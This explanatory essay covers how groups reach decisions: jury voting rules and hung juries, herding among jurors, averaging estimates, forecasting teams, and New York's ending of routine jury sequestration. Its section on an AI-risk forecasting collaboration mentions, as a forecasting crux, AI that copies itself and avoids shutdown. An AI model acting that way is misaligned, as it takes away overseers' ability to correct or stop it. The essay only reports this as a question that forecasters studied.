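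Between 1980 and 1997, no more than 2% of federal juries hung, or failed to agree, in any year. The state courts in the study averaged 6.2%, ranging from 0.1% in one Washington county to 14.8% in Los Angeles. Prosecutors and defendants settled 31.8% of the hung cases by plea agreement, courts dismissed 21.6%, and only about a third went back to trial. A hung jury costs money and leaves people dissatisfied, but the legal system can deal with one. Pressing a group to agree is harder to justify when it can safely report that its members disagree.

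### How a majority rule turns opinions into verdicts

Jury majorities usually prevail even without a judge's intervention. Devine and colleagues describe Kalven and Zeisel's interviews with jurors from 225 real trials. Over 90% of the time, the verdict that most jurors favoured on the first ballot became the jury's verdict.

In 1973 the psychologist J. H. Davis introduced the social decision scheme, which lists the probability of each final result for every possible split on the first ballot. Under the simplest scheme, a majority rule, the jury adopts a verdict if enough members favour it at the start and otherwise reaches none.

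Suppose that 12 jurors each lean towards guilt with probability 0.6, independently of one another. The probability that exactly *k* of them lean that way is

P(*k*) = C(12, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(12 − *k*)

where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from 12. Adding up the splits that satisfy each rule gives these results:

| Votes needed | Guilty | Not guilty | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
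| Two thirds (8 of 12) | 43.8% | 5.7% | 50.5% |
| Bare majority (7 of 12) | 66.5% | 15.8% | 17.7% |

Relaxing the rule raises the chance of a verdict from 49.5% to 82.3%, even though the jurors have heard no new evidence and none has changed their mind.

The extra verdicts are also the least reliable. If the defendant is guilty and each juror has a 60% chance of being right, wrong verdicts rise from 12% of all verdicts to 19%. More generally, if guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and jurors recognise each equally well, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5 to the power of its lead in votes. An eight-to-four majority has a lead of four, so the odds are about 5 to 1. For a seven-to-five majority, they are 2.25 to 1.

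That may still be an acceptable trade when failing to decide would be harmful, because the looser rule raises the share of right verdicts by about 23 percentage points and the share of wrong ones by ten. The danger is that a group may make the trade without noticing. Members who would have kept talking until nearly everyone agreed may, in the last ten minutes, take a vote and go with the larger side.

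Real juries keep deliberating after the first ballot, so the table does not predict how many will hang. Waters and Hans, in *A Jury of One*, analysed questionnaires from 3,497 jurors who had served in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Juries in which at least about two thirds first voted to convict did so 89% of the time, and those with a first majority of that size for acquittal acquitted 87% of the time. Of the juries that started closely split, 80% had moved towards one verdict or the other by their last vote.

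### Voting in rounds until time runs out

*Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (Bannikova, Dery and colleagues, 2020) models group voting with a deadline, which neither rule in the table has. Every member first votes for their favourite option. In each later round, members who want to change their vote say so, and a random draw picks one of them to do it. Members can see the vote totals but not each other's preferences, and they cannot bargain. If no option has enough votes by the deadline, the group gets a default result that every member likes least.

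An option can still win only while it needs no more votes than there are rounds left. Members vote for the option they prefer among those that can still win.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat must agree unanimously and have two rounds for changing votes. In each round, one member is drawn at random from those willing to switch. Ann prefers X, then Y, then Z. Ben prefers Y, then Z, then X, and Cat prefers Z, then X, then Y. Each option starts with one vote and needs two more, so the group will fail unless someone switches in the first round, and all three are willing to switch. If Ann is drawn, she moves to Y, her second choice. Cat then accepts Y, her last choice, because the group will fail if she doesn't. If Ben is drawn first instead, the group agrees on Z, Ann's last choice. If Cat is drawn first, it agrees on X, Ben's last choice. The group always reaches unanimity, but the first draw determines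 which option it agrees on.

Bannikova and colleagues prove that a group reaches agreement only if the number of first votes for some option, plus the number of rounds for changing votes, is at least the number of votes required. If 12 jurors must be unanimous and have four rounds, a verdict needs at least eight first votes for one side, so the unanimity rule produces the same results as the two-thirds rule in the table. With five rounds, it needs seven, the same as a bare majority.

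In this model, a very short deadline leaves more groups without an agreement because only one person can switch per round. A longer deadline lets more dissenters give way, but it can also let a less popular option win. In simulations with ten voters who needed unanimity, the winner had always led or tied on the first vote when there were six rounds or fewer. With nine or more rounds, the least popular winner trailed the early leader by as much as one vote on average.

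The researchers also had 72 students play the game for course credit, eight to a game. The students' preferences were assigned at random, and they earned no points if they failed to agree. Of 120 games with only student players, 105 ended in unanimous agreement. The students had no facts or arguments to share, so their agreement is not evidence of the merits of the option they chose.

In some groups, not everyone likes the default least. A juror who believes the defendant is innocent may well prefer a hung jury to a conviction, so holding out makes sense for that juror. The dynamite charge may work partly by making jurors think a hung jury is not possible, since nearly everyone who heard it thought a verdict was required.

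### Herding and stubbornness

In *Evidence of Herding and Stubbornness in Jury Deliberations*, Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2017) used records of real juries to build a model of how jurors might have behaved. Their main data came from civil trials in Oregon and California, where three quarters of the jury had to agree. The records gave the final vote and the length of deliberation, but not how opinions changed along the way.

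The model moves forward one minute at a time:

1. The model picks one juror at random, who reconsiders with probability 1 − *s*. The quantity *s* is stubbornness, which grows by μ for every minute that the juror has held the same opinion.
2. A juror who reconsiders takes the majority's side with probability *p* and the minority's side with probability 1 − *p*. Any *p* above 0.5 means that jurors herd, or tend to follow the majority.
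3. The jury may then stop. It is more likely to stop if it has enough votes for a verdict, and more likely still if it is close to unanimous.

While the jury lacks the votes for a verdict, a factor *f* slows the growth of stubbornness. The researchers looked for the values that made the recorded votes and deliberation times most likely.

The fitted values of *p* were about 0.96 and 0.98 for six-person civil juries, and between 0.75 and 0.87 for juries of twelve. This could help explain why earlier research found that larger juries hang more often. The model fitted the records much worse when the researchers removed either herding or the growth of stubbornness.

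In Oregon's twelve-person juries, deadlock seems to have kept jurors open to changing their minds for much longer. The fitted μ was 0.07 per minute, so a juror would stop reconsidering after about a quarter of an hour if the jury had enough votes for a verdict. With *f* at 0.028, the same juror would take more than eight hours to stop in a deadlocked jury. These estimates are rough, and deadlock made no such difference in California's six-person juries.

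The records also show that deliberation time grew only with the square root of the trial's length, so a jury that heard four times as much evidence talked for about twice as long.

*Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data* (Burghardt and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of herding among jurors, but most of the data differed from the model by more than chance would explain. A bigger problem is that jurors can agree without influencing one another, since strong evidence can lead all twelve to the same view. The researchers partly allowed for this by testing a model with two kinds of trial and independent jurors, which fitted worse in all but one set of cases. Real cases vary in more than two ways, however, so the size of the herding effect is less certain than its existence. Burghardt and colleagues do not claim that herding makes verdicts worse.

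### When the majority is right

The Supreme Court defended the Allen charge by arguing that a juror who faces a large majority has good reason to distrust their own judgment. The arithmetic above supports the Court. If jurors are right 60% of the time and judge independently, the odds that a ten-to-two majority is right are about 26 to 1, so a dissenter with no special information ought to give way. A small majority deserves much less deference. With jurors of the same ability, the minority in the four-to-two juries that Smith and Kassin created would be right almost a third of the time.

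The argument depends on the majority having formed its views independently and on the dissenter having no information that the others lack. If several members joined the majority because others already had, its size overstates the evidence. In a hidden profile like Bowman's, a lone objector could be the one with the fact that matters.

The survey by Waters and Hans gives some idea of how often real dissenters yield without being convinced. It included a question about what verdict each juror would have given as a "one-person jury". Between 38% and 54% of juries, depending on how the researchers measured the jury's decision, had at least one member whose own verdict differed from the group's. Dissenters whom the others had persuaded should not appear in these figures, because their own verdict would match the jury's. But some jurors may have answered with the view they held before deliberating,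 in which case the true figures are lower.

Dissenters who gave in to the majority were less certain of their votes than the majority was, which fits the Court's view of a sensible juror giving way. But they were also more likely than holdouts to say they had too little time to express their views. Jurors who favoured acquittal against a majority for conviction held out 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% of those who favoured conviction against a majority for acquittal. The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt may give a juror who wants to acquit a respectable reason to hold out.

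A dissenter who explains their reasons before yielding at least gives the group a chance to use them, but one who yields because time is short may leave the people acting on the decision unaware that anyone disagreed, as happened with the officials who launched Challenger.

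## Judging apart and judging together

Estimates and probabilities, like jurors' votes, are less informative when people copy one another. Simple statistics show how much accuracy a group loses when its members make the same mistakes.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose that *n* people estimate the same quantity, that their errors average out to zero in the long run, and that each estimate has variance s² (its average squared error). If the errors of any two people have correlation *r*, then

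variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

This formula comes from adding the *n* variances of s² and the n(n − 1) covariances of rs² between one person and another, then dividing by n². As the group grows, the term containing *n* shrinks, but the bare *r* stays the same. The square root of the variance is the typical error, which the table shows for people who are each typically off by 20.

| People averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
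|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 14.2 |

If each person's estimate is typically off by 20, the average of two independent estimates is typically off by 14.1. The average of ten estimates whose errors correlate at 0.5 is slightly worse, typically off by 14.8, and adding 90 more people with the same correlation reduces that only to 14.2.

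The formula also assumes that the group has no shared bias. If everyone's estimate tends to be 15 too high, the average of ten otherwise independent estimates is typically off by 16.3, and the average of a million is still off by 15.

In the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the students showed such a bias before they heard from one another. Their typical first estimate was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. For the border between Switzerland and Italy, which is 734 km long, it was 338 km.

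"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* estimates together and takes the *n*th root, so that a few enormous guesses do not dominate. For Switzerland's population density, which is 184 people per square kilometre, the geometric mean was 132 and the ordinary average was 2,644. The ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. When the researchers averaged the logarithms of the estimates, which amounts to using the geometric mean, the figure was 77.1%.

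### What changes when people see other estimates

In the earlier example, two people guess 80 and 130 when the truth is 100. If they see each other's guesses and each moves halfway towards the average, their guesses become 92.5 and 117.5. The average is still 105, so the group is no worse off, and each person is closer to the truth. If they move nine tenths of the way, their guesses become 102.5 and 107.5, and anyone who asks them for advice will hear two similar numbers, both too high.

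Lorenz and colleagues call this the range reduction effect. To measure it, they sorted each group's twelve estimates and counted how far out from the middle they had to go to enclose the true value. A group scored six if the truth lay between the two middle estimates and zero if it lay outside all twelve. Groups whose members saw one another's estimates scored about one point lower than groups whose members did not, so an adviser would have to include one more estimate at each end to capture the truth. The effects were weaker for easier questions.

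The slight fall in the group's collective error was partly luck. Some students saw only the ordinary average of the group's estimates. That average was usually too high and most of their own estimates were too low, so seeing it moved them in the right direction. On questions with a different bias, seeing the average could have made their estimates worse.

Convergence damages the average itself when the people who know most move as far as everyone else, or further. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, reanalysed the Zurich data and found that a simple rule described how students revised their answers:

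new estimate = (own estimate)^0.47 × (others' estimate)^0.53

By this rule, a student who first guessed 200 and saw that the others' geometric mean was 800 would move to about 417. But the exponents are averages. Some students ignored the others' mean, and some adopted it almost completely.

The students who changed their estimates least were worth listening to. On the border question, the geometric mean for the whole crowd was 302 km, while the students who resisted influence had first guessed 714 km on average. People who know something about a subject have a reason to keep their estimates. The researchers chose their cut-off for "resisting" from the same answers they tested it on, though without using the true value. Two other versions of the method gave 689 and 780 km. Tests on new questions are needed to show how often the method works, since some people resist influence without knowing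 anything about the subject. Still, weighting people by the confidence they declared brought no improvement.

How a group rewards its members also seems to affect how much they copy each other. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues had 141 people in groups of four to eight place dots on a map of London to answer questions such as where most of the city's Korean residents live. Everyone answered twice, and on some questions they saw the group's average position in between. People earned entries in a prize draw for accurate individual answers on some trials and for an accurate group average on others.

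In one small study, when the reward depended on each person's own answer, people who saw the average answer moved towards it, and the group's final answer was further from the truth. When the reward depended on the group's answer, seeing the average did no harm. This makes sense because the average is usually better than one's own guess, so someone who wants to be personally right should move towards it. But if everyone does so, the group loses what each person knew separately. The evidence that diversity differed overall between the two reward schemes was weak.

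### When discussion does better

Hearing other people sometimes helps, and Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that this depends on how the first estimates are spread. They compare a group whose members all have equal influence with one in which a single member has more:

group estimate = ω × (that member's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (average of all estimates)

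Everyone counts equally when ω is 0, and one person decides when it is 1. Any member of the group is equally likely to be the influential one.

Suppose the truth is 100, nine members say 90, and the tenth says 1,000. The average is 181. If ω is one third and the influential member is one of the nine, the group's estimate falls to 151, which is closer to the truth. If the influential member is the one who said 1,000, the estimate rises to 454. Unequal influence therefore improves the estimate in nine of the ten possible cases. The theoretical model measures how often a group gets closer, not how far off it is when it gets worse. In this example, the average squared error is less than half as large under equal influence, and a launch team should care about the one bad case.

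The researchers then reanalysed four published experiments, with 2,885 people in 99 groups. They treated the average estimate before contact as reflecting equal influence and the average afterwards as reflecting less equal influence, because some people always sway others more. For each question they calculated whether the first estimates were closer to a bell curve or to a lopsided distribution, with many low guesses and a few huge ones. Contact reduced the group's error when the estimates were lopsided and increased it when they were closer to a bell curve. Most of the questions produced lopsided estimates, so the harm that Lorenz and colleagues warned of is far from universal.

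But the comparison is with the ordinary average, which a few huge guesses can distort. In the example above, the group could have reached 90 without talking by taking the median of its first estimates. Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean*. Groups of three pupils, some as young as 11, guessed the number of sweets in a jar, first alone and then together. For 96 of the 147 pupils, the group's answer was closer than their own first guess. But the group answers were no more accurate than the geometric mean of the three first guesses, which can be calculated without discussion.

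These pupils were all looking at the same jar, but discussion has much more to offer when each member knows something different. That is the weak point in *Should juries deliberate?*, which argues that they should not, because deliberation destroys the independence that the Condorcet jury theorem requires. The theorem states that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. When each has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The paper adds that, in experiments, unstructured discussion has made judgments worse in several respects.

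By the same theorem, when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, an independent majority vote is even more likely to be wrong. In Bowman's hidden-profile experiment, 13% of students preferred the better drug before talking. If three of them had voted independently, their majority would have been right about 5% of the time. Even the hurried groups were right 27% of the time.

Separate estimates are better than discussion when everyone has seen much the same evidence and their errors run in both directions. If a few estimates are wildly high, the group can take the median or geometric mean before trying anything slower. Discussion is worthwhile when someone may know a fact that the others lack, especially one that would correct a bias they all share.

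### Jurors who talk before the evidence is complete

Discussion can also come too early. American judges traditionally forbid jurors to discuss a case with one another until they have heard all the evidence, for fear that jurors will make up their minds too soon. Arizona and several other states have relaxed the rule. In Arizona's civil trials, jurors may discuss the evidence during breaks, as long as they are all in the jury room.

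Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises a test of this by Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung (2018). They let only some of their mock juries discuss the evidence after the plaintiff's case and before the defendant's. They also varied whether the strong evidence came early or late and which side it favoured, so that they could distinguish a preference for one side from a preference for whatever the jurors heard first or last.

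Juries that talked early gave more weight to the evidence that came after their discussion. The common worry had been that early discussion would commit jurors to the plaintiff, who goes first. Kerr and Jung suggest that jurors treated the earlier evidence as "already covered" and spent their final deliberations on the rest. The share of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that could talk early and those that could not.

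Earlier field research had found no systematic effect on verdicts. Kerr and Jung can explain this, because strong evidence comes early in some trials and late in others, and favours different sides, so the biases would cancel out across many cases. They could still affect the verdict in any one case.

The experiment used evenly balanced cases and a single short discussion halfway through. Frequent discussions might produce less bias, and very short ones might not leave jurors feeling that they had covered anything. The finding is still a reason for caution when groups meet repeatedly while evidence is coming in. A team that discussed the test data in the morning may hardly look at it again in the evening, when a late report arrives and the decision is due.

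### Estimating alone, talking, then estimating again

One compromise, which researchers call estimate-talk-estimate, is for members to write down their own estimates, discuss them, and then each make a new one. Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, ran a fast version on video calls with 650 students in Buenos Aires. The students had 20 seconds to guess the market price of each of eight paintings. Groups of five then discussed four of the paintings for two minutes each and tried to agree on a price. Finally, everyone had another 20 seconds per painting to revise their own guess.

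After talking, members were more confident and their estimates were closer together, much as in Zurich. Groups that began with more varied estimates converged more. That may be reasonable, since varied opinions can indicate that people have independent evidence worth learning from. But these students had little evidence, because the researchers had not invited anyone with serious training in art. The study measured convergence, not accuracy, and left out 13 groups that failed to agree on every painting.

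A private estimate made after discussion does not always improve on the group's answer. In the experiment with the jars of sweets, Ioannou and colleagues asked pupils for a new private estimate after their group had agreed on one. The new estimate was closer to the truth than the pupil's first estimate for only 76 of the 147 pupils, whereas the group's answer was closer for 96. The average error was still lower than at the start, but some pupils had moved away from a good answer.

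The first step, estimating privately, is harder to do without. Private estimates record what each person thought before anyone else spoke, so the group can later see who changed their mind and can still average the original estimates. The group can also check whether the estimates are lopsided without knowing the right answer. According to Almaatouq and colleagues, whether they are lopsided is the main thing to know before deciding how much to let people influence one another.

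The Delphi method takes the compromise further by removing the conversation. A coordinator sends each participant a private questionnaire, collects the answers and reports them back without names. The report may list the individual estimates, give their average, or include the participants' arguments. Participants then answer again, and after the last round the coordinator takes the mean or median. Minority jurors in mock trials felt pressure to agree, and anonymity should weaken that pressure because participants don't know who gave which estimate.

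*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) in which estimates were more accurate with feedback, whether statistics or arguments, than without it. Given that result, the paper calls the Zurich finding surprising. The two results are easier to reconcile if the effect of feedback depends on the question. Statistical feedback helps people whose estimates are far from everyone else's, but it cannot correct an error that everyone makes. Arguments at least let a participant pass on a fact.

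Collecting separate judgments and then sharing them takes time. In the experiment with paintings, estimating, talking and estimating again took 160 seconds per painting, eight times as long as a private guess. Each Delphi round lasts as long as the slowest participant takes to reply, plus the time the coordinator needs to write up the answers. If a panel has an hour to answer each questionnaire, three rounds will take most of a working morning.

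Most of the gain may come early, however. In one of the games in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six guessed proportions and saw one another's answers between rounds. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median person's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and only to 9.8 after the second. A group in a hurry could reasonably stop after one exchange. But participants exchanged only numbers, and a panel whose members must explain their reasons may need another round to respond to one another.

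### What teams added to forecasts

The experiments so far took minutes and mostly asked about things that somebody already knew, while forecasting tournaments let people work for months on questions that nobody can yet answer. US intelligence agencies sponsored a tournament in which five university groups competed over two years to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, describes the approach of the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania. Its volunteers, who had no classified information, did better when they were trained in probability and when they worked in teams. The project also tracked results and put the top 2% of forecasters into elite teams.

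*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers 743 of the project's forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts of 199 events. Working in a team that shared information and discussed its reasoning was one of the main predictors of accuracy. Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* reports an advantage of about 10% for teams. If that refers to Brier scores, a team would score about 0.18 when individuals scored 0.20.

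Unlike the students in Zurich, these teams exchanged reasons and news as well as numbers, had time to look things up, and eventually learned from outcomes how well they were doing. A team that meets for the first time in an emergency has none of these advantages, and its members probably won't have had training in probability either.

The elite teams' results are harder to interpret. People who do exceptionally well in one year usually do less well in the next, because part of their success was luck. In *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, Mellers (2015) reports that the project's top performers, called "superforecasters", avoided this decline two years in a row. They were working with one another by then, so teamwork may have helped, but the project had selected them because they were good. Their success is therefore weaker evidence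 for teamwork than the ordinary teams' results.

No published experiment seems to have directly tested how much accuracy a team loses when it has to forecast quickly. Such a test would give teams the same questions about real events, randomly assign them a short or a long deadline, and score their probabilities once the outcomes were known. The nearest evidence comes from *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, in which forecasters who deliberated longer and updated their forecasts more often were more accurate. But careful people may do both and also be better forecasters for other reasons, so this does not show that an extra hour would improve anyone's forecast.

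### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Two groups of forecasters still disagreed about AI after four months of discussion. In 2022, a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to discuss threats to humanity's survival. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that the discussion moved neither group much, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

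They suggest that people search for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they note that those most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The most worried also overestimated how worried other people were. Near-term results have not settled who is right. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

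In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. It asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

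| Median forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute looked at several possible explanations for the disagreement. Poor understanding was unlikely to be the cause, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explained little. The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by an average of only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

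That figure is small partly because a forecaster's possible future forecasts, weighted by their chances, must average out to the current forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster should already have changed it. In an example from the institute, a forecaster who puts the risk at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2%, while a no, the more likely answer, would raise it by less than five points, to 29.7%.

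The two sides disagreed more about how to reason than about particular facts. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct. They also expected much faster change. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. The groups were closer on the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

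Pooling facts cannot resolve a disagreement like this, and averaging doesn't do much better. The ordinary average of the final medians is about 10% and their geometric mean is about 1.5%, so the choice of formula changes the answer more than sixfold. The group could still be useful to someone who has to act, because people who will never agree on a probability may agree on what to do about it. One participant said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response.

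The project had 22 participants. The concerned ones came through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The institute had chosen both groups because they disagreed strongly, so an ordinary panel would probably converge more. Even the small movement was not all due to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a change they could have learned about from the news.

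## What shutting out the outside world does to juries

Some of the forecasters who argued about AI risk changed their minds because of the news. Courts sometimes sequester juries to keep jurors from doing the same. Few groups are isolated from the outside world as deliberately.

### What sequestration forbids

Under full sequestration, jurors live together for the whole trial, usually in a hotel, while court officers guard them. Welty, in *Jury Sequestration*, distinguishes this from partial sequestration, in which jurors sleep at home but stay together, apart from everyone else, during the court day. A court can also sequester jurors only once they begin deliberating.

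Hannaford-Agor, in *Court Security Includes Jurors, Too*, advises courts that must sequester a jury to restrict its access to television, telephones and newspapers, and to run background checks on hotel and restaurant staff. The jurors in O.J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial had their telephone calls and family visits monitored and their newspapers censored, according to the Los Angeles Times. New York law bars officers who keep a jury together during a trial from talking to jurors about anything connected with the trial, or letting anyone else do so (Public.Law, *N.Y. Criminal Procedure Law Section 270.45*, 2014).

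These rules protect jurors from outside information and from tampering. A newspaper may report a confession that the judge has ruled the jury must not hear, or a neighbour may offer an opinion. Somebody may also bribe or threaten a juror. According to the federal courts' website, U.S. Courts, judges and marshals have housed jurors in secret hotels and changed the pickup points and vehicles used to take them to court. But the trial of the mob boss John Gotti is the only one in Brooklyn's federal courthouse with a fully anonymous and sequestered jury, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Balancing Juror Security With the Right to a Fair Trial*.

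Nobody has a reliable national count of sequestered juries. After the Simpson verdict in 1995, Tom Munsterman of the National Center for State Courts told the Los Angeles Times that he would be surprised if American courts sequestered 100 juries a year out of 150,000 jury trials, or about 0.07%. He probably meant juries isolated for a whole trial, because until that year New York alone had been sending hundreds of deliberating juries to hotels annually. Welty, who teaches criminal law in North Carolina, cites a 2008 study by Hannaford-Agor that put the figure at 24% of trials, but suspects that it used a very broad definition of sequestration. Welty could not recall a single sequestered jury in North Carolina.

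Cost is one reason sequestration is rare. Welty gives estimates of $360,000 for sequestering the jury in Casey Anthony's murder trial and nearly $3 million for the Simpson jury. The Simpson jurors spent 265 days in sequestration, which works out to about $11,000 a day.

### New York sends its juries home

Until 1995, New York was the only state that required judges to sequester the deliberating jury in every criminal case, according to *Continuing Jury Reform in New York State* (2001), a report by the state's courts. That year the legislature allowed judges to send deliberating jurors home for up to 24 hours, or longer over a weekend or holiday. The new rule did not apply to the most serious cases, class A felonies such as murder and violent felonies of class B or C. It was temporary, and the state's chief court administrator had to report on how it worked.

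*Separation and Sequestration of Deliberating Juries in Criminal Trials* (Lippman, 1997) is the nearest thing to a test of sequestration. It covered 688 juries that separated between July 1995 and February 1997, and only one case ended in a mistrial because of the separation. Juries that went home and juries that stayed together deliberated for about the same length of time. In a larger count of 935 cases, nobody alleged tampering. The state saved over $1.85 million, about three quarters of it on overtime and other security costs.

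The absence of known tampering in 935 cases makes it unlikely that tampering often comes to light, but it could still do so occasionally. If it came to light in one case in 300, the chance of seeing none in 935 cases would be about 4%. If it came to light in one case in 1,000, the chance would be about 39%. Successful tampering might never be discovered, and neither might a juror who read about the case at home and kept quiet.

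Courts usually have only the jurors' word for what they did at home. In a Bronx case from 2000, published by FindLaw, a judge had to send a sequestered jury home for the weekend because the hotels were full. The judge told the jurors not to follow the case in newspapers or on radio or television, and to report anyone who approached them about it. On Monday the judge questioned the jurors one at a time, and each said they had obeyed. Most probably had, but a juror who had not would have had good reason to lie.

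A bigger flaw is that the two groups of juries were not alike. Juries stayed in hotels in the gravest cases, which attract reporters and in which a defendant facing decades in prison has the most reason to threaten a juror. Judges could also sequester a jury in a less serious case if they saw a particular risk. The juries that went home were therefore the least likely to have trouble, whether or not sequestration does any good.

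The same flaw affects the comparison of deliberation times. Critics of sequestration say that jurors who want to go home rush their verdicts. Sequestered juries did not finish sooner than the others, but serious cases tend to have longer trials, and Burghardt and colleagues found that longer trials lead to longer deliberations. If sequestered juries heard much longer trials and still deliberated no longer than the others, they may have been rushing. Or the trials may have been about equally long, and sequestration may have had no effect on speed.

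A better comparison was possible because the rule changed on a known date for some cases and not for others. Suppose that juries in less serious cases deliberated for eight hours on average before July 1995 and nine hours afterwards, while juries in the most serious cases took 12 hours in both periods. The extra hour would be a reasonable estimate of the effect of going home, since anything else that changed in New York's courts at the time should have affected the most serious cases too. Choosing at random which eligible juries went home would have been even better.

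Even that would have measured only speed. Lippman counted mistrials and hours, not whether verdicts were right. Comparing each verdict with the trial judge's opinion, as Spencer did, is less helpful here than it looks, because the judge knows about evidence the jury was not allowed to hear. If jurors at home learned of a suppressed confession and convicted because of it, they might agree with the judge more often, but only because they had information that sequestration is meant to keep from them.

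Lippman seems to have recognised the limits of the evidence. The report recommended making the new rule permanent for the cases it already covered, but extending it to the most serious cases, other than capital ones, only as an experiment. New York was still automatically sequestering juries in the most serious cases in January 2001, but on May 30 that year the legislature gave judges permanent discretion in all of them, without that experiment. In *People v Taylor*, a ruling in a Brooklyn murder case, Del Giudice (2011) wrote that the usefulness of sequestration "was shown to be inconsequential", although nobody had shown this for murder trials.

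The change was still defensible. Sequestration was costing the state an estimated $4 million a year, and by April 1999 the new rule had spared over 14,000 people a stay away from home. It is fair to ask for evidence of benefit when a restriction is known to burden thousands of people, and New York's defenders of sequestration had little.

Lippman also reported that juries became more representative, because people who could not stay away overnight for family or religious reasons were now able to serve. This is plausible, and it would matter for any group that meets behind closed doors, because requiring isolation also limits who can join. But around the same time, in January 1996, New York abolished automatic exemptions from jury service for more than 20 occupations, as well as those for clergy and for people who looked after children during the day. It is hard to separate the effect of that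 reform from the effect of letting juries go home in Lippman's data.

### What isolation does to the jurors

The best evidence of harm concerns stress. The National Center for State Courts' *Through the Eyes of the Juror* (1998) drew on information from more than 1,300 judges, jurors and people who reported for jury duty but never sat on a case. Judges rated sequestration for an entire trial the second greatest source of stress for jurors, at 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 4. The judges were estimating what jurors felt, and many probably had little experience of sequestered juries.

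The manual suggests that one reason isolation hurts is that jurors who hear disturbing evidence are not allowed to turn to family and friends, as people normally would. Even jurors who go home during a trial must not discuss the case, but sequestered jurors also lose ordinary company. Testimony to Canada's parliament offers some indirect support (openparliament.ca, 2017). A researcher who had repeated much of the 1998 study testified that the American jurors had found the ban on discussing the case less stressful than the researcher's own sample did. The researcher believed this was because the Americans could talk about the case after the trial.

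McQuiston (2021) lists sequestration and being unable to discuss the trial among the contributors to juror stress in a summary of research on the subject. One of the studies found that 36% of jurors met the criteria for a mood or anxiety disorder during the trial, and another found that 35% had symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards. But these rates are for jury service as a whole. Judges tend to sequester juries in long, violent and notorious trials, which would be hard on jurors even if they slept at home. The National Center for State Courts found much milder effects across ordinary cases. About a third of people who reported for duty felt some stress, and few reached clinical levels.

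Most accounts of how isolation affects a jury's thinking are anecdotes, and many come from the Simpson trial. Welty reports that the jury revolted over the restrictions. One juror, Lionel Cryer, told the Los Angeles Times that sequestration had made him "stir-crazy", and he went to hospital with high blood pressure during the trial. After nearly nine months, the jury deliberated for about four hours before acquitting Simpson. Neil Vidmar, a jury researcher at Duke University, doubted that the jurors could have weighed both sides properly in that time.

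Isolation may work like a deadline, because jurors who badly want to leave have a reason to settle for any verdict. A dissenter might give way just to go home, much as minority jurors gave way after the dynamite charge. But the Simpson jurors may equally have decided quickly because they already agreed. Cryer was unsure whether sequestration had done more harm than good.

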